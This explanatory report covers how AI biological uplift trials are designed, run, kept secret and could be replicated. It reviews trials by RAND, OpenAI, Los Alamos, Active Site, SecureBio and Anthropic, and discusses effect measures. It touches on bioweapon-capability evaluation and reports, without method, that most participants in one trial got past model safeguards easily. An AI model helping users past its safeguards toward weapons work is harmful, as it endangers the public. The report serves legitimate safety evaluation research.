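# Confidential replication of AI biological uplift trials by several teams

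## What an uplift trial measures and why secret trials are hard to check

A biological uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on biology tasks. Researchers compare people who have access with similar people who use ordinary tools, usually web search, and call the improvement uplift. AI developers, government institutes and private contractors run these trials mainly to judge whether a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Usually one team runs a trial once and publishes only part of what it did, because the full details could help someone cause harm or reveal a company's confidential information. Outsiders who doubt a result then have little information they can use to check it. It is still unclear whether the organisations that run these trials could check one another's work under shared confidentiality, and which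 errors each kind of check would catch.

The word "uplift" has no single agreed meaning. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that the research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ties it to harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, has meant a change in performance from one model version to the next. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the word a misnomer because it implies a gain, although measured uplift can be zero or negative.

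### How a trial works

An uplift trial has two groups of participants, or arms. The AI arm gets the AI system, normally along with the internet, while the control arm gets only the internet. Without a control arm, researchers couldn't tell whether a participant who succeeded with a chatbot would have done just as well with a search engine. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it uses an internet-only comparison because the usefulness of AI has to be measured against the most easily accessible alternative.

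An uplift trial assigns participants to its arms at random. If volunteers chose for themselves, the keenest or most computer-literate might all pick the AI, and their head start would look like uplift. With random assignment, the arms differ at the outset only by chance, and statistics can estimate how large that difference is likely to be. The assignment also has to be honest, and a careful team lets others check that it was. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 laboratory trial by the research group Active Site, in which an independent statistician used a public source of random numbers to assign 153 novices. The team had registered in advance when it would read that source, so no one could redraw the groups until they looked favourable.

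Teams can rarely blind participants, who know whether they have an AI system and may try more or less hard because of what they expect from it. Teams can still keep graders from knowing which arm the work came from. At Active Site, two couriers collected the participants' samples, and staff mixed samples from both arms before anyone assessed them. With written work, a team can remove names, though the style of an AI-assisted answer may still reveal that AI was used.

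A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures, such as whether a participant finishes a laboratory task or scores above a set mark on a written plan. Teams should fix the main endpoint in a dated record before they know the results, a practice called preregistration. Otherwise, a team with ten outcomes to choose from can nearly always find one that looks striking. Endpoints sometimes change for good reasons. Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for one task after their study had ended but before they knew which participants were in which arm, and they reported the change. Readers can judge whether the change was reasonable only because the protocol was made public.

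In a hypothetical trial, a team recruits 40 people with no laboratory training and randomly assigns 20 to an AI arm and 20 to a control arm. Everyone has a day to write a plan for a harmless laboratory procedure, and a plan passes if blinded graders score it above a fixed mark. In the AI arm, 9 of the 20 people pass (45 percent), compared with 6 of the 20 in the control arm (30 percent). The risk ratio is the AI arm's success rate divided by the control arm's, or 45 / 30 = 1.5. The difference between the rates is 45 − 30 = 15 percentage points.

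The risk ratio and the difference are both useful. If only 3 people had passed in the AI arm and 2 in the control arm, the risk ratio would still be 1.5, but the difference would be 5 percentage points, and one person would account for all of it.

Even the original result is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from about 0.66 to 3.4. The results from these 40 people are therefore compatible with AI access cutting the pass rate by a third or more than tripling it. The interval also leaves out uncertainty from grading. If a second grader failed two of the nine successful plans in the AI arm, the pass rate there would drop to 35 percent and the risk ratio to 1.17, and the measured gain would shrink by two thirds, to 5 percentage points.

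### Written tasks and laboratory work

Many trials are done entirely on paper or on a computer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Researchers commonly remove the safeguards in such work to learn what the model could contribute if the safeguards failed. Other computer-based studies use existing tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked through question sets and coding tasks that researchers had written to test AI models.

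In a wet-lab trial, participants do physical laboratory work. This takes more effort to run, but it tests whether people can carry out a plan, since someone with a correct plan may still be unable to culture a cell. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an account of a pilot study at Los Alamos, starts from the observation that untrained people in biology are more often held back by a lack of skill than by a lack of knowledge. It adds that such studies can take months to plan and run. The Active Site trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants received objectives and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed.

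Graders of written plans rely on judgement and may reward fluent prose, which an AI system can easily supply. Laboratory endpoints depend less on judgement, since an instrument often takes the measurement, but so few novices may reach them that there are hardly any successes to compare.

### Why developers and governments run them

Large AI developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger protections once a model crosses a stated capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced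 team would otherwise have to recruit. Both thresholds depend on what people can do with the model's help, which is what an uplift trial estimates.

Anthropic uses uplift trials as evidence for these decisions, along with automated tests, expert probing and outside assessments. It may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier. As a precaution, it treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities, without claiming certainty, and protects them accordingly. A faulty trial does limited damage if the company already has the safeguards in place. It is more dangerous if the company leaves out a safeguard because the result was reassuring. That could happen at the CB-2 threshold, which Anthropic concluded Mythos 5.1 does not cross.

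AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) says the institute shares its findings on chemical and biological risk directly with leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments to inform decisions about deployment and policy. Contractors do some of the testing. Signature Science (2026), for example, advertises that it designs laboratory tests of uplift from AI models.

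Benchmarks are cheaper than uplift trials. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to the model, with no human participants, and anyone with access can quickly rerun it on the next model. For some years, models scored below human experts, and a developer could use those results to argue that the models added little to what a determined person could already find out. Developers can no longer make that argument because models now outscore experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation group METR. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that includes images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 in Anthropic's testing, compared with an expert average of 0.221.

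A high benchmark score does not establish that a model provides uplift either. Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model's ability to spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help a user rescue a failed experiment. The models available at the time of the Active Site trial did very well on biology benchmarks, yet 5.2 percent of the trial's AI arm completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the control arm. Those models are now more than a year old, and the result is weak evidence about their successors. Testing the successors requires another trial with new participants, but METR notes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

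### Two reasons for secrecy

Some of what a trial produces is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. The grading rubric and chat logs can be hazardous, as can the participants' answers. A good rubric for grading a weapons plan is close to a list of what a working plan must contain, and the chat logs contain advice from a model with its safeguards off. Even a table of which steps novices failed and which they completed might help someone planning an attack.

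The other reason for secrecy is commercial. A trial may involve an unreleased model, and its records can reveal how the developer configures and tests its systems. A contractor's task set may be the product it sells. AISI observes that some developers of specialised biological AI tools likewise withhold details, both to protect commercial value and to limit misuse.

These motives are reasons to withhold details from different people. An information hazard is a reason to keep a rubric from the public, but hardly from a rival developer's biosecurity staff, who handle similar material every day. A developer protecting trade secrets would least want a rival to see them, but might accept a government laboratory bound to silence. Any arrangement for mutual checking has to satisfy both concerns. Outsiders often cannot tell which concern explains a given omission, or whether the missing detail was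 just embarrassing.

Uplift trial results are often redacted or not published at all. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is redacted and includes a section on the scope of the redactions. Of the 16 uplift studies in various fields that practitioners discussed with Paskov and colleagues, 3 were not expected to be published.

Outsiders need to see a trial's tasks, grading rubric and data to check its result. Without the tasks, they cannot judge whether the work resembled the steps where a real attacker would get stuck, or whether it was so easy that both arms were bound to do well. Without the rubric, they cannot tell whether graders gave marks for substance or for polish. Without the data, they cannot check how the analysts counted participants who dropped out, or any control participants who secretly used AI. In the Active Site trial, one such decision determined whether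 the result for a single task was statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level. The P value was 0.059 with everyone included and 0.025 among those who had attended nearly all the sessions. Hong and colleagues reported both figures, but a two-sentence summary of a secret trial would have had room for only one.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review, assessed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 from the public evidence. It pointed out that the decision depended on evaluations that need human participants or experts. Those evaluations are also the evidence that readers are least able to repeat.

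### Three ways to check a trial

In a reanalysis, a second team examines the data and records of a completed trial. In the invented trial, the second team would regrade the 40 plans and recompute the risk ratio, and it might find the two doubtful passes.

A direct replication is a new trial that follows the original protocol as closely as possible. Another team would recruit 40 new novices and use the same task, rubric and AI model to see whether the 15-point gap was due to chance.

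A conceptual replication addresses the same question with independently chosen participants, tasks or grading. If AI access helped people write one particular plan but made no difference to any comparable task, this check is the most likely to show it.

Kelly and colleagues distinguish reproducibility (the same data and the same analysis), robustness (the same data and a different analysis) and replicability (new data on the same question). They stress that these are partly independent, so a result that passes one check may fail another. A reanalysis can test the first two, but testing replicability requires new participants. They cite figures from the social and behavioural sciences, where only about a third of reanalyses closely match the original result and only about half of published claims hold up with new data. In fields that require authors to share data and code, roughly a quarter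 of articles contain non-trivial coding errors. Nobody has comparable figures for biological uplift trials.

As of early December 2026, no programme for confidentially replicating such trials is publicly known. Web and news searches found none, but this is weak evidence of absence because governments and companies could be running one without announcing it. The nearest public example is a reanalysis of a trial whose results were already published. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio re-examined the Active Site participants' chat logs and notebooks, and lowered the count of people in the AI arm who had completed one decisive step from 56 to 29.

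Developers let outside evaluators assess their models in other areas. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research before the model's release, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the published summary. METR made its own assessment rather than repeating a trial that Anthropic had already run.

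## The trials run so far and what they found

In the first large public trials, from January 2024, participants did all the work on paper. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, plan biological attacks with or without a language model. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* reported no significant difference between the plans. Compared with the internet-only groups, people who used one of the two models scored slightly lower and those who used the other scored slightly higher. Both models were public versions that refused some requests, so the result may reflect those refusals as much as limits in the models' knowledge.

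OpenAI's trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), enrolled 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The AI arm used a version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. AI access raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these two trials are weak evidence about current models.

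In 2025 Anthropic tested novices on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, first with Claude 3.7 and then with Claude 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes the gains as notable and reports that they contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Meta's 2025 model card for Llama 4 Maverick mentions a novice uplift trial but gives no results.

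### Two trials at the bench

In the pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make harmless bacteria take up a gene and produce a protein from it, a routine procedure that takes about three days. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four.

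Participants who failed could try again, but the published counts for the control arm are inconsistent. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that one more control participant succeeded on the second attempt, which makes two out of five, but it gives the total as three out of five. The AI arm finished with four out of five. The risk ratio after two attempts is therefore either 2.0 or 1.33, depending on which figure is wrong. Anyone with access to the laboratory's records could quickly check which is correct.

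Laboratory staff also helped participants in both arms when they got stuck, which probably raised both success rates. The researchers concluded that the control arm found the task too easy for the trial to reveal much about uplift. In an earlier version of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could handle audio and video, and its instructions often mentioned a red button on equipment that had none. The text-only o1 seemed to fix this, though participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

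The Los Alamos researchers argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation for uplift studies to keep pursuing statistical significance, and that the studies should instead record in detail where participants succeed or fail. This is a reasonable response to having ten participants. However, a second team would have no overall figure to confirm or overturn, and the two teams would have to compare descriptions.

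Hong and colleagues instead recruited novices for the much larger Active Site trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, funded the trial along with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no funder had authority over the design.

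The AI arm could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. It also received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out during the trial, so its tools changed partway through. The control arm could use the internet, but AI services were blocked on the network and on each device. Four of its 76 members admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before randomisation.

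Participants worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three formed the "core sequence", which stands in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team kept the tasks separate and used low-risk materials, so nobody carried out the whole process. Unlike a real attacker, participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

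The primary endpoint was completing the core sequence, which 4 of the 77 people in the AI arm and 5 of the 76 in the control arm did. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These data are consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to AI multiplying them by about two and a half. Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

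The individual tasks had more successes to compare. Active Site reports success rates of 82 percent in the AI arm and 78 percent in the control arm for measuring liquids, 69 and 55 for cell culture, 18 and 12 for virus production, 10 and 7 for RNA measurement, and 16 and 18 for DNA assembly. Only the cell culture gap came close to statistical significance. In that task, the AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

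Because so few people completed the core sequence, the team pooled the five tasks in an analysis it had not planned. The statistical model estimated a separate effect of AI access on each task but treated the effects as related, so results from the other tasks informed the estimate for a task with few successes. It also allowed for differences in participants' overall skill. The estimated risk ratio for the core sequence was 1.32, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35, meaning there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies in that range if the model's assumptions hold. For a typical new task of the same kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

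The trial therefore produced two risk ratios for the same endpoint, one below 1 and one above it. The first is based on the nine people who finished the core sequence, while the second uses everybody's results on all five tasks. The pooled figure is probably the better guide to the average effect, but it depends on the assumption that a benefit in cell culture is informative about DNA assembly. There are reasons to doubt that. Hong and colleagues found that participants easily got step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, but that for DNA assembly the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

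The AI arm also got further through the intermediate steps, leading on 21 of 22 monitored steps according to the paper and 16 of 17 according to Active Site's plain-language summary. Both counts look like stronger evidence than they are, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to reappear at every later step. A separate analysis of how far each person got estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

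Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI arm came to think less of the AI's help, while people in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, although those who were struggling may have used them more.

Hong and colleagues published their study plan, statistical plan and analysis code. The paper's list of publicly available material does not include the participants' chat logs.

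### Novices at the computer

The largest published gains come from a trial by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The trial's paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, lists no outside funder in its acknowledgements. The researchers gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Participants in the AI arm could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The models' safeguards were on, unlike in Active Site's trial.

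Ten of the 57 participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long coding task, either with or without AI. The results on six of the eight benchmarks therefore depend on the first ten people. Alternation lets researchers compare each person's results with and without AI, which removes differences in ability, but it does not show how the results would vary with another ten people.

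The headline result, reported as novices with AI being 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, is an odds ratio, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so at 5 percent accuracy the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18 percent. The researchers reported a rise from approximately 5 percent to over 17 percent, so the risk ratio (one accuracy divided by the other) is nearer 3.5 than 4.16. That is still a large gain, although the novices with AI got most answers wrong.

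On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it, while experts using the internet but no AI scored 0.222. The novices with AI also scored higher than experts on a test about human pathogens, 0.413 to 0.310, but lower on molecular biology, 0.253 to 0.325.

AI access helped on every benchmark except a long virology design task, where the control arm scored 0.582 and the AI arm 0.534. The researchers suggest that giving every participant the key scientific paper made the task too easy for the control arm, because nobody had to search for it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. A second team could easily test the first explanation by withholding the paper.

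On most of the benchmarks, the best model working alone outscored the novices using AI. On the molecular biology test it scored 0.492, nearly twice their average. The model can produce the finished answer in tasks like these, and the trial partly measured whether participants recognised a good answer and submitted it.

The researchers also report that 89.6 percent of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, based on written responses that gave no indication of difficulty. Some of these participants may have run into refusals and not mentioned them. The paper gives aggregate results and omits operational detail, and some of the question sets are private.

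### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

Anthropic's 2026 trials moved from novices to people with doctorates. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists without weapons expertise had 16 hours, spread over three days, to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 "critical failures", any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The participants used an earlier version of the model without its safeguards.

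The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Five runs by the model without a human averaged 4.0. The internet-only control arm had just six people. Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview protocols as significantly better than the control arm's, but the text of the card does not give that arm's average number of failures. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, lists mean scores in its chart from 0.27 for a control arm to 0.68 for the model working alone. The chart also includes an earlier trial with its own controls, and the summary does not specify which control arm scored 0.27.

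That earlier trial tested Claude Opus 4.5 with ten people in the AI arm and eleven controls. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 reported a gain of 1.97 times the control score. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than those who later used Opus 4.6. The newer model may have been worse at this task, the two groups of ten may have differed in skill by chance, or the extra day given to the Opus 4.5 group may have helped, although the total working time was the same. If factors like these can move the average by one failure, the improvement from 5.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview is hard to interpret.

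No participant produced a protocol free of critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would count as a notable capability, and the average with Mythos Preview was well above that.

The company reported no control arm for its other trial of Mythos Preview. Ten PhD biologists had up to 16 hours to write a plan for a catastrophic biological event, and outside experts judged both how much the model had contributed and whether the plan could work. No plan did well on both criteria. With no comparison group, the graders had to estimate what each participant could have done without the model.

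For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic repeated this trial with five teams of three, each combining a biologist, an expert in using language models and someone with operational experience. The teams assessed their own uplift as moderate to high at most stages, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic published no scores. In the card's section on chemical weapons, the company does describe an internet-only control group and reports significant uplift, but gives no figures.

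The same card describes an exercise with a harmless purpose, in which six teams devised a strategy for protecting crops from an engineered plant disease. Each team paired a biologist who had a doctorate with an expert in language models, and all of them used Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were specialists in the field and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed every specialist team, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. The teams spent 16 hours on work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

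Three months later Anthropic ran the exercise again with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist ones. This time the specialists scored marginally higher, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The new model may have helped generalists less, but with five or six teams a change in the ranking could easily be luck. The two runs are the closest the public record comes to a repeated trial, but Anthropic conducted both, used different models and had no team working without AI, so there is no way to tell from them whether the change was real or due to chance.

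Anthropic's human testing of Mythos 5.1 consisted of this exercise and expert probing, with no controlled trial. Testing of Mythos 5.2, released in November, again included team exercises, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's main findings that no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility and that graders estimated reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model does not cross the company's threshold for novel weapons, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed that conclusion.

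Anthropic also asks participants whether they could have done the work without the model. In the Mythos 5.1 exercise, seven of nine thought it would have been impossible. With Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 thought the bacteriophage task would have been impossible in the 16 hours available, and 14 of 16 thought the same of the rare-earth task. These are guesses, which a control arm would test. People who have just spent two days relying on a tool may underestimate how well they would have done without it.

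The table leaves out the 2024 trials and Anthropic's earlier novice trials, whose models are out of date.

| Trial | Participants | AI system | Comparison | Task | Main result | Published detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 laboratory employees new to wet-lab work | ChatGPT o1 | Internet only | Three-day bench procedure | 3 of 5 finished at first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without | Task, materials and counts, with one inconsistency |
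| Active Site, 2025 | 153 novices | Models from three developers, filters off | Internet only | Five bench tasks over eight weeks | Core sequence: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; pooled risk ratio about 1.3 | Study plans, code and results, but no chat logs |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | 57 novices | Several models, safeguards on | Internet only | Eight computer-based benchmarks | Accuracy about 5% without AI, over 17% with it | Aggregate results; some questions private |
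| Anthropic, Mythos Preview protocol trial, 2026 | 28 biologists with doctorates, in three arms | Mythos Preview without safeguards; Opus 4.6 | Internet only (6 people) | Written virology protocol | 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 | Group averages; no rubric or protocols |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview scenario trial, 2026 | 10 biologists with doctorates | Mythos Preview | None reported | Written catastrophic scenario | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed | Verbal summary |
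| Anthropic, Mythos 5 scenario trial, 2026 | Five teams of three | Mythos 5 | None reported | Written catastrophic scenario | Teams reported moderate to high uplift; every plan had critical gaps | Verbal summary |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 exercise, 2026 | Five biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Mythos 5.1 | Specialists against generalists, all with AI | Written crop-protection strategy | Specialists marginally ahead | Summary and one rating count |

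### Written work and bench work compared

The gains are larger on computer tasks than at the bench, but the usual way of reporting them exaggerates the difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, compares the 4.16 figure with the Active Site result and infers that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It repeats the phrase "times more accurate" without mentioning that 4.16 is an odds ratio. Risk ratios give a fairer comparison, at about 3.5 for the computer tasks and about 1.4 for a typical bench task.

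The difference between the two trials is smaller still in percentage points. AI access raised accuracy on the computer tasks by roughly 12 points. Across Active Site's five bench tasks, the AI arm's success rate was 5 points higher on average, ranging from 14 points higher in cell culture to 2 points lower in DNA assembly. The ratio for the computer tasks is so large partly because novices without AI got very few answers right. The two scales measure slightly different things, since one counts correct answers and the other counts people who succeeded, but the comparison is a reason not to treat the trials as opposites.

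Differences between models probably explain little of the remaining gap, because both trials used the mid-2025 generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4. The type of work is a more likely explanation. Participants can submit a model's answer to a written question, but at the bench they still have to keep the cells alive. Differences between participants may also matter. Both trials recruited novices, but some participants in the computer trial had experience testing language models. Active Site's novices had a four-hour introduction, and 40 percent of its AI arm never uploaded an image to the model.

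In the protocol trials with trained biologists, participants did better with AI, but every protocol contained errors that would have made it fail. Average scores would therefore show a gain, while the number of workable protocols would be zero in both arms. Both results would be accurate, but a developer deciding on safeguards could reach different conclusions depending on which one was reported.

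The bench trials also used older models, none released after August 2025. The written trials include models from autumn 2026 but cannot show whether those models help more at the bench. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating its trial as the technology changes. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* urged Anthropic to expand its human-run evaluations and to work with third parties. As of early December 2026, no second team is known to have published a rerun of any of these trials.

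## Making participants, control groups, tasks and grading comparable

A team that reruns one of these trials has to decide who counts as a novice, what the control group may look up, which task to set and what score counts as a pass. Any of these decisions can change the measured uplift as much as a new AI model can. If two teams make different choices and get different results, nobody can tell whether the models, the participants or the methods caused the difference. Harmonization means agreeing on enough of these choices beforehand to make the results comparable.

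Much of the practical advice comes from people who have run such studies. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 of them and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology, with a median of 110 participants. From the interviews, Paskov and colleagues identified nine recurring problems and nine partial remedies, including shared task libraries, agreed control conditions and fixed model versions. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company and one for a government, so the interviews are weak evidence of how AI companies and governments run their secret trials.

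In May 2026 Kelly and colleagues published 33 guidelines for randomized trials of AI, drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Some are strict, such as the recommendation that a new claim that AI caused an effect have a P value below 0.005. Even Active Site's closest result missed that threshold by a wide margin. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following the guidelines produces better studies.

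In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. The criteria cover only benchmarks, but an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift trials, again based on interviews with practitioners.

### One result, several measures of uplift

Even two teams with identical data can report different uplift, because there are several ways to compare two success rates.

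| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 5 points | 2.1 |
| 50% | 100% | 2.0 | 50 points | infinite |
| 90% | 95% | 1.06 | 5 points | 2.1 |

The first two rows have the same risk ratio, but if 1,000 people attempted the task, AI would add 50 successes in the first row and 500 in the second. The odds ratio in the second row is infinite because nobody in the AI arm fails, so calculating it means dividing by zero. The first and last rows have the same difference and odds ratio, but AI doubles the success rate in the first row and barely changes it in the last. If we compare failure rates instead, the effect looks larger in the last row, where AI halves the rate.

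Anthropic's protocol trial counted the failures in each protocol. The average count was about a third lower with Mythos Preview than with the older model, but no participant wrote a flawless protocol, so a risk ratio for that outcome would have been undefined.

Rubric scores cause more confusion, because a ratio of scores looks like a ratio of success rates. Suppose plans in the control arm average 50 points out of 100 and plans in the AI arm average 60, and the scores in each arm follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. The same plans can then produce three different ratios. The ratio of the average scores is 1.2. With a pass mark of 50, half the control arm and about 75 percent of the AI arm pass, so the risk ratio is 1.5. With a pass mark of 80, about 2.3 percent and 9.1 percent pass, so the risk ratio is 4.0.

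The ratio of scores also depends on how many points everyone gets automatically. If averages of 50 and 60 include 20 points that everyone gets for filling in each section, removing those points would lower the averages to 30 and 40 and raise the ratio from 1.2 to 1.33, with no change in the plans. Anthropic's figure of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 is a ratio of scores, so it can't sensibly be compared with Active Site's pooled risk ratio of about 1.4 for a typical bench task.

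Researchers often try to get round this by dividing the difference in averages by the standard deviation, a measure called Cohen's d. Here it would be 10 / 15, or 0.67. But a team that recruited a more uniform group, with a standard deviation of 7.5, would get 1.33 for the same ten-point gain.

The best and easiest remedy is the one Kelly and colleagues recommend: report the effect in its original units, with the number of people, the average and the standard deviation for each arm. For a pass-or-fail endpoint, the counts are enough. Anyone can then calculate whichever measure they prefer, and counts such as 9 of 20 in one arm and 6 of 20 in the other seem unlikely to help someone build a weapon.

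### Novices and experts

The trials define "novice" differently. Active Site allowed up to two weeks of bench experience and Los Alamos allowed none, while some of Scale AI and SecureBio's novices came from outside science. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with something like an undergraduate science degree, which describes only some of these participants.

The term "expert" is defined just as loosely. OpenAI's experts in 2024 were biologists with doctorates, but in its crop-protection exercise Anthropic counted people with the same qualification as generalists unless they specialised in the field. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, but those experts had only the internet. An expert who uses AI at work every day might have scored much higher.

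Two teams can test the same model on the same task and still get different results because they define "novice" differently. Suppose people who have taken a laboratory course pass the task 40 percent of the time without AI and 50 percent with it, while people who have never been in a laboratory pass 5 percent of the time without AI and 20 percent with it. If one team recruits four in five of its participants from the first group and the rest from the second, its pass rates are 33 percent without AI and 44 percent with it, a risk ratio of 1.33. If the other team recruits only one in five from the first group, its pass rates are 12 and 26 percent, a risk ratio of 2.17.

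If the teams had recorded who had taken a course, they could correct for this afterwards. Each team would calculate separate pass rates for people who had and had not taken one, then combine them in an agreed proportion. With an even split, both teams would get pass rates of 22.5 and 35 percent, a risk ratio of 1.56. This method needs only a table of counts, so teams could use it even if they could not show each other a single plan. It does not work for very small trials, because five people per arm are too few to divide into groups, and it cannot correct for a difference that nobody measured.

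Participants would be easier to compare across trials if every trial collected the same minimum set of facts about them. The set might include hours of practice in each technique the task requires, level and field of study, experience with AI, and the score on a short practice task. Hours of practice would be more useful than degrees, since someone can hold a doctorate in biology without ever having cultured a cell. Kelly and colleagues want teams to collect such data before assigning anyone to an arm, because people who already know their assignment may answer differently. In trials with fewer than 500 people, they also recommend randomizing within groups of similar skill, so that one arm doesn't get most of the skilled participants by chance.

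Teams should measure participants' skill with AI separately. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner with AI would probably gain little, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another said that people often confuse how well participants use a model now with how well the public will use it in a few years. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs some idea of that future use, but a trial with untrained users measures only current use.

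Training can narrow the gap, but if only the AI arm attends, the instructor's examples may also teach its participants some biology. McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both arms, as Active Site did. Their interviewees had seen participants use AI too little, and also too much, forgetting that they could still search the internet.

Secrecy makes it harder to choose participants. McCaslin and colleagues warn that organisations may fall back on their own employees or on people with a security clearance. Employees of an AI company may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and people with a clearance may know far more about the subject. Colleagues are also more likely to help one another. Two confidential trials could therefore agree because both recruited people with clearances.

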